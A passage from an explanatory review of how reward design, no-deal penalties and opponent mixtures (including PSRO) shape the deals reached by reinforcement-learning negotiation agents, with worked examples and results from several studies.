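This peaks at the same point as its square, x² − x³, whose slope is 2x − 3x². Setting the slope to zero gives x = 2/3, so the risk-neutral party gets two thirds of the pie.

The risk-neutral party gets the larger share because holding out for more is a gamble. Suppose each side could demand slightly more than half, at some risk that the talks collapse. The risk-neutral party would accept twice as much risk as the other party, whose square-root utility makes a little extra pie worth less relative to what it would lose. The two are equally willing to gamble only when the risk-neutral party's share is twice the other's.

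The prediction that risk aversion weakens a bargainer has exceptions. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that risk aversion is not always a disadvantage when the possible agreements themselves involve risk. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, call the link between risk aversion and weak bargaining "highly fragile".

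*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Bargaining under Risk and Asymmetric Information* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2020) tested whether deep reinforcement learning agents follow this pattern. Two agents move around a grid and claim each cell they step on. Each agent's payoff is the fraction of the grid it has claimed when time runs out. If either steps on a cell the other has claimed, the negotiation fails and both get −1.

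The agents' neural networks estimated the probabilities of different payoffs from each move, not just the average. To make an agent risk-averse, Schmid and colleagues had it choose the move whose worst outcomes had the highest average, a measure called conditional value at risk. Suppose a bold move yields 0.6 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise, while a safe move always yields 0.4. The bold move has the higher overall average, 0.44, but its worst fifth of outcomes average −0.2, so an agent that considers only that fifth chooses the safe move.

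Schmid and colleagues varied both agents' risk aversion, trained each pair for 120,000 episodes and averaged the shares over the last 500. Agents tended to get a smaller share when they were more risk-averse and a larger share when their opponents were, which is the direction Nash's solution predicts. The paper shows the shares only in a colour-coded chart, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

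The fact that the more cautious agent gets less does not favour Nash's solution over its rivals, because in the pie example the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules also give the risk-neutral party more than half. The two-thirds prediction also does not apply directly to these agents, because conditional value at risk is not the kind of utility function that Nash assumed. The cautious agent may get less simply because it avoids cells its opponent might have claimed, and so claims fewer itself.

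The same study also gave the parties unequal information, since only the seller knew whether an item was of low or high quality. A low-quality item was worth 0.1 to the seller and 0.3 to the buyer, and a high-quality item was worth 0.4 and 0.6, so every sale could benefit both. Over 12 training runs, the agents agreed least often when the two qualities were about equally common.

Self-interest can explain this without any failure to learn. The buyer's bid sets the price, so a seller does best to accept any bid above its own value. If p is the share of low-quality items, a buyer that bids just above 0.1 gets only those items and earns about 0.2p on average. A buyer that bids just above 0.4 gets every item and earns about 0.2 − 0.3p. The low bid earns more when p exceeds 0.4, but it leaves every high-quality item unsold. At p = 0.5, the buyer's best strategy prevents half of the worthwhile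 trades.

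## How does the reward change the deals?

Most of the learners described so far maximised their own payoff. A designer can instead include the other party's payoff in the reward, which may change how efficient the deals are, how the agents divide the gains, or both. The reward for failing to agree can also change the split, even if failures are rare.

### Four rewards in the three-issue game

The simplest reward is an agent's own payoff. A second is the sum of both payoffs. A third starts from the agent's own payoff and subtracts a penalty for inequality, using a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed to describe human behaviour. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, turned that formula into a training reward. Their "fair" version is

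reward = own payoff − 0.75 × |difference between the two payoffs|

The fourth is the Nash product. The table applies all four to the three-issue game. Where a cell has two numbers, the first agent's reward comes first.

| Deal | Own payoff | Sum | Own payoff less inequality penalty | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 and 3 | 6 | 3 and 3 | 9 |
| (4, 4) | 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 16 |
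| (5, 3) | 5 and 3 | 8 | 3.5 and 1.5 | 15 |
| (6, 0) | 6 and 0 | 6 | 1.5 and −4.5 | 0 |

A deal with the highest possible sum is always efficient, because making one party better off without making the other worse off would raise the sum. But this reward, like the utilitarian rule, gives the agents no reason to prefer (4, 4) to (5, 3).

With the inequality penalty, both agents get their highest reward at (4, 4), but only because the penalty rate of 0.75 is large enough. Along the middle of the frontier, each point the first agent gains widens the gap between the payoffs by 2, so the rate must exceed 0.5 to stop that agent from asking for more. At a rate of 0.4, its best deal would be (5, 3). The penalty can also give an agent a higher reward for a wasteful deal than for an efficient one. The second agent's payoff is 3 at both (3, 3) and (5, 3), but its reward is twice as high at (3, 3), the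 wasteful deal.

The penalty also depends on the units of each party's points, because it subtracts one party's points from the other's. If the first agent's values double, the Nash deal gives payoffs of (8, 4) and the first agent's reward is 5. That agent would get 5.25 by taking only issue 3, for payoffs of (6, 5). The same deal still maximizes the Nash product.

### The gradient of the log Nash product

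Maximising a product is equivalent to maximising its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum: log u1 + log u2. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, derived the corresponding learning rule. For a negotiation with a single payoff at the end, it amounts to replacing the reward G in the REINFORCE formula with

G1/V1 + G2/V2

G1 and G2 are the two parties' gains from the negotiation that has just ended, and V1 and V2 are their average gains under the current policies. The rule therefore weights each party by one over its average gain.

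At payoffs of (5, 3), the weights are 1/5 for the first agent and 1/3 for the second. Moving a tenth of a point from the first agent to the second subtracts 0.1/5 = 0.020 and adds 0.1/3 = 0.033, so the update favours the transfer. This advantage shrinks as the payoffs converge and disappears at (4, 4), where both weights are 1/4. With the sum as the reward, both weights are always 1, so the transfer does not change the reward.

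The gains must be measured from the disagreement point. If the first agent has an outside offer worth 2, the weights at (4, 4) become 1/2 and 1/4, which favour the first agent. The weights are equal at (5, 3), the Nash solution for that disagreement point.

The logarithm in this rule applies to average gains, so agents that alternate between (5, 3) and (3, 5) do as well as agents that always agree on (4, 4). A designer who wants every deal to be fair could instead average the logarithm of each deal's product, but that logarithm is undefined when either agent gains nothing. Researchers commonly keep payoffs above zero to avoid this. For example, *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) sets a small minimum payoff when it computes the deal with the highest Nash product.

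Adding a large constant to every payoff weakens the push towards fairness. If the constant is 5, the products at (5, 3) and (4, 4) become 80 and 81, which differ by about 1% instead of 6%. This is equivalent to moving the disagreement point to (−5, −5).

### Why a no-deal penalty is not neutral

Designers often penalise failed talks to encourage agreement. A penalty has a similar effect to the added constant, because it moves the disagreement point in the payoffs the agents learn from.

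Suppose the first agent receives −K if the talks fail, while the second receives 0. The Nash product in these trained payoffs is (u1 + K)u2. Along the middle of the frontier, where u2 = 8 − u1, it becomes

(u1 + K)(8 − u1)

This peaks at u1 = (8 − K)/2. With K = 1, the Nash solution moves from (4, 4) to (3.5, 4.5). The first agent gets less because it has more to lose from failure. At K = 2, the solution reaches the corner of the frontier at (3, 5), where it stays until K exceeds 12.

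If both agents have penalties, K1 and K2, the first agent's payoff is (8 − K1 + K2)/2. Equal penalties cancel out only if the agents' points are on the same scale. If both penalties are 1 and the first agent's values double, its penalty is worth only half a point on the original scale, and the solution moves to (4.25, 3.75) on that scale.

These results describe the Nash solution, but a learner may not reach it. A learner receives the penalty only when talks fail, and the effect on its deals depends on how the opponent responds. Against one of Chang's time-based opponents, for example, a larger penalty could make the learner settle earlier, but the opponent would not demand more in response.

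A penalty for no deal can also change which deals are worth accepting. In the price negotiations in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), a self-interested agent's reward is 1 at its own ideal price and 0 at the midpoint. Extending this linear reward gives −1 at the other party's ideal price. No deal also gives −1, so the agent gains nothing by rejecting even the worst price in the range. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* by Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), language-model sellers received −0.3 for no deal but at least 0 for any contract, so even the worst contract earned more than no deal.

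### Early experiments with prosocial rewards

The early study *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) compared selfish and prosocial rewards directly. Two agents divide a random pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent has a private value between 0 and 10 for each type of item. They take turns making proposals, and either can end the talks by accepting the other's latest one. Selfish agents receive their own payoff, prosocial agents receive the sum of the two payoffs, and neither agent receives anything if time runs out. With a fixed limit of ten turns, one agent could wait and make a lopsided final offer, so Cao and colleagues drew the limit at random between 4 and 10.

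The agents had up to two ways to communicate. On the proposal channel, they saw each other's proposed divisions, which were binding if accepted. On the message channel, they could send non-binding strings of symbols with no fixed meaning. If the proposal channel was closed, a hidden proposal still determined the division, so any agent that accepted did so without seeing what it would get.

Cao and colleagues measured the joint payoff as a share of the maximum possible, which requires giving each item to the agent that values it more. They trained 20 pairs of agents in each condition. The table shows the range of the middle half of the results.

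| Open channels | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 81–95% | 89–100% |
| Messages | 61–94% | 100% |
| Both | 81–95% | 88–100% |
| Neither | 62–97% | 93–100% |

Selfish agents averaged 87% with both channels open. With messages alone, they averaged 75%, no better than the 77% they reached without communication. Their messages were mostly one repeated symbol, and they took turns grabbing everything. A selfish agent has an incentive to exaggerate what it wants, so its partner has little reason to believe a non-binding message.

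Prosocial agents share a goal, so they have no reason to mislead each other. Their joint payoff averaged 99% with messages alone and 95% without any communication, so most of it did not depend on exchanging information. One agent can do fairly well for both by taking every item it values at all.

The selfish agents' deals may have been Pareto-efficient despite their lower scores. In one transcript, the pool contains five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A values them at 8, 7 and 1 each, and agent B at 8, 3 and 2. The last offer gives B four peppers and one cherry and A the rest, for payoffs of 37 to A and 35 to B. The total of 72 is 94% of the maximum, 77, but no other split of whole items would make one agent better off without making the other worse off. The split with the highest Nash product gives A all the cherries and B everything else, for payoffs of 35 to A and 42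 to B.

Cao and colleagues describe the selfish agents' deals on the proposal channel as fair because the two agents obtained roughly equal shares, both above 50%, of the value available to each. These shares are averages over many random pools, so individual deals could still have been lopsided. They do not report how far the deals were from the Nash solution.

### A reward for efficient contracts

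Another early study, *Prosocial or Selfish?* (Sunder, Vig and colleagues, 2018), used a different kind of prosocial reward. Two agents decide which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each agent has private values for the clauses, some positive and some negative, with the positive values adding up to 12 and the negative to −12. The agents exchange up to 30 complete drafts. A neural network chooses how many clauses to change in the other agent's last draft, and a fixed rule then makes the changes that gain the agent the most points.

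A selfish agent receives the points it earns. A prosocial agent also receives only its own points, and only if the deal is "optimal", meaning Pareto-efficient with a positive score for both parties. Otherwise, it receives −0.5. Both kinds of agent receive −0.5 if they reach no deal. The prosocial reward encourages efficiency but does not reward an even division.

Sunder and colleagues trained three pairs of agents and tested each pair on 30,000 negotiations. They scaled the scores so that 1 is the most an agent can earn. The best deals would average 0.70 for each agent.

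| Pair | Agreements | Optimal deals, as a share of agreements | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prosocial agents | 96.2% | 85.6% | 0.65 and 0.66 |
| Two selfish agents | 88.3% | 84.8% | 0.54 and 0.69 |
| One selfish, one prosocial | 91.9% | 94.4% | 0.73 and 0.55 |

The two prosocial agents agreed more often than the two selfish agents, but their agreements were hardly more efficient. The prosocial agents sometimes accepted clauses that were bad for both. Sunder and colleagues attribute the mixed pair's high efficiency to the selfish agent's rejection of such clauses. The prosocial pair also divided the points more evenly, even though neither agent's reward required it.

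Thirty-eight of the researchers' colleagues then played three rounds against each agent. The fifth agent in the table switches among the strategies of the other four.

| Agent, with its training partner in brackets | Agreements | Optimal deals, as a share of all talks | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial (prosocial) | 87.4% | 70.9% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Prosocial (selfish) | 92.9% | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
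| Selfish (selfish) | 73.8% | 60.2% | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Selfish (prosocial) | 72.3% | 59.4% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Switching | 88.3% | 56.4% | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The agents all scored about the same, but people scored much higher against the prosocial ones. The experiment may understate how cooperative people are in ordinary negotiations, because it paid participants a bonus for every game in which they outscored the agent.

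### Training on the Nash product

Recent studies have trained deep reinforcement learning agents on objectives closely related to the Nash product, but mostly in social dilemmas where agents don't make or accept offers. Xu, Braud and colleagues used CleanUp, a game in which seven agents pick apples that grow only if someone spends time cleaning a river. Agents that maximised the sum of log payoffs picked about 120 apples per episode in total, and each picked a similar number. Agents that maximised the ordinary sum picked only about 40 in total, and two of the seven picked nearly all of them.

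The sum of payoffs is the total harvest, so perfectly trained agents could not harvest less by maximising it, and the gap must come from difficulties in learning. Xu, Braud and colleagues suggest that an agent rewarded for everyone's apples struggles to tell which ones its own actions helped produce. Dividing each agent's contribution by its average payoff reduces this noise. Giving the other agents' log payoffs a weight of 0.7 worked even better than giving them full weight.

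The same team's next study, *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller difference with another training algorithm. It used a family of objectives that weights each agent by 1/V^α. An α of 0 gives the sum, an α of 1 gives the log Nash product, and at very large values only the worst-off agent counts. At (5, 3), the second agent's weight is 1.7 times the first's if α is 1 and 2.8 times if α is 2. Higher α generally made the harvest more equal, but the advantage in total apples was minimal in CleanUp. Training also became unstable when α exceeded 1, because it depended so heavily on the agents that were learning worst.

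Groups with similar total rewards can differ greatly in fairness. In a five-agent version of CleanUp, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports that one group picked 1,405 apples and another picked 1,353. Their Nash products, calculated after adding a constant to each payoff, were 65 and 270 respectively. In a different harvesting game, however, choosing training settings by their Nash product made some agents equal by cutting their production to the level of ordinary selfish learners. An outcome that maximizes the Nash product over all possible outcomes is always efficient, but the highest product among a few imperfectly trained groups may come from an inefficient one.

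Li and colleagues used the Nash product differently in Deal or No Deal, as a way to value outcomes while searching through possible moves.

### Who would choose a fair reward?

Rewarding agents for the Nash product tests whether training can find the Nash solution, which is not trivial when values are private. It doesn't show that bargaining leads to that solution, since the reward already favours it. Garrido-Merchán points out that choosing between the Nash product and another fairness rule means choosing an axiom, not an optimiser.

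It is also unclear why a self-interested owner would use such a reward. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, argue that an agent representing someone should advance that person's interests. They warn that friendly language models may reveal private information unprompted and give in at the first resistance. Their reward always rises with the agent's payoff, but rises fastest around a fair and efficient reference deal. If that deal is worth 6 points out of 10, improving from 6 to 8 adds 0.28 to the reward, while improving from 8 to 10 adds only 0.18. The agent therefore has less reason to risk a good deal for a lopsided one.

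Sunder and colleagues' tests between separately trained agents support the concern about exploitation. The agent from the prosocial pair scored only 0.44 against the agent from the selfish pair, which scored 0.75. Selfishness helped much less against selfish opponents. When the agent from the selfish pair met the selfish agent from the mixed pair, they agreed only 59% of the time and scored 0.48 and 0.42. Replacing either with the agent from the prosocial pair would have changed that side's score by at most 0.03.

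A fairer reward may not reduce the owner's payoff much when the other party is a person who can walk away. Chawla and colleagues tested agents with about 100 people each in the negotiation task Deal or No Deal. A selfish agent, rewarded with its own payoff, and a fair agent, whose reward included the inequality penalty, had trained against the same imitation of a human negotiator. The selfish agent scored more per agreement, 6.96 points against 6.32, but failed to agree in 20% of its negotiations, compared with 5% for the fair agent. Counting those failures as zero, the selfish agent averaged 5.58 and the fair agent 5.99. That difference could be due to chance, but people clearly scored more with agents trained on the fair reward.

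The inequality penalty can protect an owner from exploitation. Suppose the second agent in the three-issue game receives a final offer. If its reward is its own payoff, it should accept any positive amount. With the inequality penalty, it should reject any efficient offer that leaves it with less than 2.25 points, because the penalty would outweigh the payoff. This makes its threat to reject such offers credible, so a first agent that knows this can safely demand no more than 5.25 points.

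The Nash product offers no such protection. An agent trained on it would accept any deal that leaves both sides better off than no deal, and it would have no reason to hold out for (3, 5) instead of (5, 3), since both have a product of 15. Neither Sunder and colleagues nor Chawla and colleagues tested an agent trained on the Nash product, so it is unclear how vulnerable one would be in practice.

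A platform that serves both sides, or a developer whose agents represent both, might still choose the Nash product as the reward. It loses business when deals fail, and customers who regularly get poor deals may leave. *Incentive-Aligned Vehicle-to-Vehicle Energy Trading via Nash-Integrated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related design for electric cars that trade power. During training, a coordinator subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward, proportional to the squared distance between the agent's price and the "Nash price", halfway between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price.

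That price is the Nash solution only if both traders bid honestly. If a seller's cost is 60 and a buyer's value is 100, the Nash price is 80. But if the buyer bids 100 and the seller asks for 90, the coordinator's target becomes 95, which gives the seller 35 of the 40 points of surplus. The coordinator could calculate the true midpoint in a simulation that gives it the seller's cost and the buyer's value, but real traders would still have reasons to bluff.

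## How does the mix of training opponents change the deals?

An agent that maximises only its own payoff can learn very different habits from different opponents. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) gives two reasons for training against a single fixed opponent: it gives the learner a stable target, and it avoids the poor equilibria that two agents can reach when they learn together. But the learner may do badly against other opponents. A designer can instead build up a varied population of opponents, freezing each one before the learner trains against it.

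### Policy Space Response Oracles

In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced a general way to build such a population, called Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO). It starts with a pool of policies for each player, which may contain just one policy that plays at random. It then repeats four steps:

1. Play every policy in one pool against every policy in the other, and record the average payoffs in a table.
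2. Use the table to choose a mixture of opponents, which sets how often the learner will meet each policy.
3. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from that mixture, so that it comes close to a best response.
4. Add the new policies to the pools.

The "oracle" in the name is the training procedure that produces the best response. The payoff table has an entry for every pairing of policies, so two pools of 10 policies need 100 entries, and adding one policy to each pool adds 21 more. In Deal or No Deal, Li and colleagues trained each new policy for 10,000 games and estimated each table entry from 200 simulated games.

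The designer's main decision is how to choose the mixture of training opponents. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) lists two common rules. The uniform rule gives every policy in the pool the same probability. The equilibrium rule uses the mixtures from a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table.

A small example shows why this choice matters. Suppose each pool for the three-issue game contains a soft policy and a tough one, with these payoffs:

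| | Soft second agent | Tough second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Soft first agent | (4, 4) | (3, 5) |
| Tough first agent | (5, 3) | No deal, (0, 0) |

Under the uniform rule, half of the learner's opponents are tough. On average, a tough reply then earns 2.5 and a soft reply earns 3.5, so the learner should become soft. If only a tenth of the opponents were tough, a tough reply would earn 4.5 and a soft one 3.9, so the same selfish learner should become tough.

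### Choosing opponents by the Nash product

In a paper first posted in 2023 and since revised, Li and colleagues proposed using the Nash bargaining solution to choose the mixture. Their algorithm assigns a probability to each pair of policies and searches for the probabilities whose average payoffs have the highest Nash product. It starts with equal probabilities and takes a small step along the gradient of the log Nash product. The resulting numbers may not be valid probabilities, so it replaces them with the nearest valid set. It repeats these steps many times and keeps the best mixture it has found.

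Taking the logarithm makes the product concave, so gradient ascent can't get stuck on a lower peak. The original product is not concave, which can cause trouble for standard optimisation methods.

In the example, the algorithm starts with a probability of 1/4 on each of the four pairs, for average payoffs of (3, 3). The payoffs add up to 8 in each of the three pairs that reach a deal, so the gradient raises their probabilities equally. That probability comes from the pair of tough policies until it has none left. The algorithm ends with 1/3 on each of the other pairs and average payoffs of (4, 4).

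Li and colleagues proved that the remaining gap in the log product shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of steps, so taking four times as many steps halves the guaranteed maximum gap. The proof assumes that every pair of policies gives both players at least some minimum amount more than they would get with no deal. The example breaks this assumption because two tough policies never agree, but the algorithm still finds the solution. A real pool is quite likely to contain policies that never agree with each other, especially early in training.

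A variant chooses a separate mixture for each player, so the two players' policies vary independently. In the example, it makes both players always soft, because any independent chance of being tough risks a failed deal. The table compares the opponents the first agent would face under each rule.

| How the designer chooses opponents | Share that are tough | Tough reply earns | Soft reply earns |
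|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/2 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| Nash equilibrium with mixing | 1/4 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Nash bargaining solution over pairs | 1/3 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| Nash bargaining solution, separate mixtures | 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 |

The last row shows that training against fair opponents does not necessarily make the learner fair. The Nash product determines which opponents the learner trains against, but the learner's reward may still be its own payoff. The best reply to opponents that always give way is then to demand more. Including a few tough opponents in the mixture removes that incentive.

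Another proposed rule deals with the temptation directly by allowing only correlated equilibria, in which a coordinator privately tells each player which policy to use and neither player gains by disobeying. It picks the one with the highest Nash product. In the example, the equal mixture of three pairs is a correlated equilibrium, but always pairing two soft policies is not, because either player could gain by switching to the tough one.

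### Searching with guessed preferences

For Deal or No Deal, Li and colleagues trained the best responses with tree search, which tries out possible continuations of the talks before each move. An agent needs the opponent's private values to predict how the opponent will respond, and it doesn't have them. The search therefore works with guesses. Before each move, it runs 300 simulations, each with these steps:

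1. A neural network takes in the agent's own values and the offers so far. It outputs probabilities for how much the opponent values each type of item, and the search draws one set of values from them.
2. The search draws an opponent policy from the training mixture, giving more weight to policies that would have been likely to make the offers seen so far.
3. The search plays the negotiation forward against that opponent. When it reaches a situation it has not yet explored, a second network estimates the final payoff.

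The agent then makes the move that the simulations tried most often.

The network that predicts item values is trained on finished training games, for which the simulator can provide the true values. It predicts the value of each item type separately, so the values may not add up to the required total. For example, the earlier pool of one book, two hats and three balls must be worth 10 points. If the values drawn are 2 for a book, 3 for a hat and 1 for a ball, the pool would be worth 11, so the search replaces them with the nearest valid set, which is 1, 3 and 1.

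The weights on the policies follow Bayes' rule. Suppose a third of the opponents in the mixture are tough and the rest are soft. If tough opponents open by demanding everything 80% of the time and soft ones do so 20% of the time, such an opening raises the probability that the opponent is tough from 1/3 to 2/3.

In tests averaged over 30 runs against a self-play opponent, search quickly reached a payoff that a deep Q-network without search had not reached after 20,000 games. The learned guesses about the opponent's values were at first about as useful as random ones, but with more data they became about as useful as the exact probabilities. These tests measured only the learner's own payoff, so they show that search finds stronger replies but not whether it finds fairer deals.

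The designer can also choose what the search maximizes. Li and colleagues tried four objectives: the agent's own payoff, the sum of both payoffs, its own payoff with a penalty for inequality, and the Nash product. Changing the objective has much the same effect as changing the reward, so it is hard to tell how much the opponent mix contributed to their later results with people.

### Closing the gap to the frontier in Colored Trails

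The clearest test of the mixtures themselves used Colored Trails, a game in which players trade coloured chips and move across a board towards a flag. To step onto a neighbouring tile, a player must give up a chip of the same colour. In the version Li and colleagues used, two proposers each offer a trade to a third player, who accepts one offer or neither. The proposers can see the third player's chips but not each other's. A player's score falls by 25 points for each step between it and the flag and rises by 10 for each chip it holds. Its payoff is the improvement in its score.

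The game has few enough moves that the agents did not need search and learned with deep Q-networks instead. Li and colleagues could therefore compare the rules for choosing opponents without also changing what a search maximised. They measured the average distance between the agents' outcomes and the Pareto frontier, including on boards the agents had not trained on.

Opponent mixtures based on the Nash product took five of the top six places. The best one, which chooses probabilities over combinations of policies, beat the next best rule by 3 points. That lead is modest in a game where a single chip is worth 10 points, but the strong showing of Nash-product mixtures doesn't depend on one rule. In one example, outcomes moved towards the Pareto frontier during training, though not in a straight line.

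This is evidence that the mix of training opponents can make deals more efficient even when the learners are selfish, but distance to the Pareto frontier does not measure fairness.

Li and colleagues found a similar advantage in Sheriff, a game in which a smuggler offers an inspector a bribe not to search the cargo. Choosing the mix of opponents to maximise the Nash product or the sum of payoffs led to higher combined payoffs than most other rules did. Two older rules that don't use the Nash product came closest to a Nash equilibrium. A designer may therefore have to choose between agents that are hard to exploit and agents that reach high combined payoffs.

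More recent studies of PSRO in bargaining have mostly tried to find equilibria. *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (2025) uses a game in which players divide items and each has a private outside offer. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to find approximate equilibria from as few as 500 recorded negotiations, without letting the agents play new ones.

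### Playing with people

Li and colleagues also tested whether PSRO agents could bargain with people in Deal or No Deal without training on any human data. They simulated games between every pair of 113 agents and chose five for the study:

- A self-play agent: a deep Q-network without search, chosen for its high individual and combined payoffs.
- Two competitive PSRO agents, chosen because they earned the most for themselves.
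- A cooperative PSRO agent, chosen for its high combined payoffs and Nash products.
- A fair PSRO agent, chosen because its payoffs differed least from its partners'.

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online platform, and paid them a bonus of 10 cents per point. After exclusions, 129 people played 547 games with the agents, each meeting any given agent at most once. Another 217 people played 483 games with one another. Each Nash product in the table is the two sides' average payoffs multiplied together.

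| Agent | Agent's average | Person's average | Nash product with people | Nash product with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 6.50 | 5.86 | 38.1 | 23.5 |
| Competitive A | 5.49 | 5.14 | 28.1 | 24.7 |
| Competitive B | 5.54 | 6.00 | 33.1 | 25.4 |
| Cooperative | 6.17 | 6.71 | 41.4 | 44.5 |
| Fair | 5.98 | 7.39 | 44.2 | 42.6 |
| Two people | 6.93 | 6.93 | 48.0 | – |

People earned 1.53 points more on average with the fair agent than with the self-play agent, a clear difference. The fair agent itself earned 0.52 points less than the self-play agent, but the uncertainty ranges of those two averages overlap, so the true loss may be small or zero. No agent matched the Nash product of human pairs.

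The fair agent achieved a higher Nash product than the self-play agent because it and its human partners earned more points in total, 13.37 per game compared with 12.36. Its split was less even. The fair agent averaged 1.41 points less than its partners, whereas the self-play agent averaged 0.64 more than its partners. Splitting each total equally would have given products of 44.7 and 38.2, almost the same as the actual ones. The larger total came from fewer failed talks, better trades or both.

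The competitive agents earned the most in the simulated tournament but did no better with people than the cooperative and fair agents. Competitive A, which searched for moves using its own payoff with an inequality penalty, did worst of all. The penalty was evidently not enough to make an agent generous or efficient with people.

Li and colleagues note that the self-play agent's Nash product rose from 23.5 to 38.1 when it played with people. The lower figure comes from games against a copy of itself, in which each side averaged only 4.85 points. In simulation, the same agent's product was about as high with other software partners as with people: 39.7 with the cooperative agent and 38.0 with the fair one. It took the larger share in both pairings, averaging 7.05 points to the cooperative agent's 5.63 and 6.96 to the fair agent's 5.47. The rise therefore has more to do with having a more accommodating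 partner than with having a human one.

### What the human study can't separate

None of the agents that bargained with people had trained with a Nash-based mixture, so the study did not test those mixtures. The cooperative agent trained against a uniform mixture. The other three PSRO agents used a rule that spreads probability as evenly as possible among policy combinations while satisfying the conditions for a correlated equilibrium or a looser version of it. The cooperative and fair agents did use the Nash product in their search, where they tried to maximise it.

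Competitive A and the fair agent chose training opponents by the same rule, yet people earned 5.14 with Competitive A and 7.39 with the fair agent. The rule therefore cannot explain the gap by itself, although it may have helped the fair agent in combination with the Nash product. The agents' searches maximised different objectives, and after training the fair agent chose moves by planning against the final opponent mixture, while Competitive A drew policies from its own pool. Li and colleagues suggest that training against many kinds of policy may have prepared the fair agent for unfamiliar partners, and they also consider its use of the Nash product a possible cause.

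The PSRO agents are also hard to compare with the self-play agent because only the PSRO agents used search. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Wellman, 2024) compared self-play and population-based methods on negotiation games over many training runs, and found that adding search during play generally improved an agent's performance, whatever its training method. The human study also used only one trained example of each agent, picked from a large pool.

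Finally, Li and colleagues' averages leave out games that reached the two-minute limit without a deal or a final turn. These were 15.2% of games with agents and 6.3% of games between people. The agents paused for about 10 seconds before each move. Long, hard-fought negotiations were more likely to run out of time, so the remaining games may make the agents look more agreeable than they were.

A cleaner experiment would retrain the fair agent several times, keep its search the same, and change only the mixture of opponents.

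### Opponents that a learner can't tell apart

A varied opponent mix helps only if the learner can adapt to each opponent. Renting and colleagues built their mix by hand from existing negotiation programs. Each training episode paired the learner with a randomly drawn program and a newly generated problem with 200 to 1,000 possible deals. Each negotiation lasted up to 40 rounds, and the learner's reward was its own payoff.

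An ordinary neural network needs inputs of a fixed size, but the number of issues varies from problem to problem. Renting and colleagues therefore represented each problem as a graph. Each possible choice on an issue, such as a delivery date, has its own node, which connects to a node for that issue. All the issue nodes connect to a central node that holds the time left. The network applies the same calculations to every node of a given type, so it can handle problems of different sizes.

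Adding competition programs to the mix could lower the agent's payoffs even against simple opponents it had previously beaten, as a small example shows. Suppose half of the opponents in the three-issue game will accept (5, 3), half insist on (3, 5), and the agent can make only one offer. If the agent can tell which kind it faces, it averages 4. If it can't, it averages 2.5 by always demanding 5 and 3 by always settling for 3. It should then settle for 3 every time, even with opponents that would have given it 5.

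The graph contained only the latest offers and how often each side had proposed each choice, so two opponents that made their concessions in different orders could look alike to the agent. Renting and colleagues also point out that many competition programs hold out until the last moment. To do well against them, an agent has to make a long series of nearly pointless offers before it can make a useful one, and random exploration seldom produces such a sequence.

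Renting (2025) includes this work in the dissertation *Learning in automated negotiation* and concludes that the agent still struggles to adapt to different kinds of opponent. Renting recommends giving the policy the full history of offers, and suggests self-play to avoid depending on a fixed set of programs. Renting also suggests training for the sum of both payoffs, which is possible in simulation because the designer knows both sides' values. But selfish agents could exploit an agent trained this way, Renting warns.

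The opponents in a test matter as much as those in training. Renting found that an agent's average payoff depends on the other agents in the tournament. In the soft and tough example, the tough policy has the higher average when less than a quarter of its opponents are tough, and the soft policy has the higher average when more than a quarter are. Adding a strong program to the test opponents can therefore change which agent looks best without improving the test. An agent's own payoff is also a poor guide to efficiency. In one of Renting's tournaments, the agent with the best results failed to reach a deal in about 11% of its negotiations.

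### Training among rivals

The opponent mix can include competitors as well as bargaining partners. In the November 2026 freight study, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues trained their original carrier policy to negotiate with one shipper at a time, without rivals. They trained a second policy alongside one or two rival carriers negotiating with the same shipper, and it earned a positive reward only if the shipper chose it.

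| Market | Isolated training: found a shipper | Isolated training: average margin | Training among rivals: found a shipper | Training among rivals: average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 62% | $90 | 92% | $29 |
| Carriers scarce | 84% | $142 | 93% | $36 |
| Shippers scarce | 16% | $41 | 92% | $36 |

The averages count a negotiation without a match as zero. The policy trained among rivals kept its match rate above 91% in all three markets, but it earned far less than the original policy in two of them. Even when shippers were scarce, the situation most like its training, it earned no more than the original. The original policy made roughly $250 per match, while the policy trained among rivals made about $40.

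The stable match rate applies only to carriers. When de Avila-Armenta and colleagues trained shipper policies in the same two ways, the policy trained among rivals found a carrier 81% to 84% of the time. In two of the three markets, it earned significantly less than each of its eight rivals.

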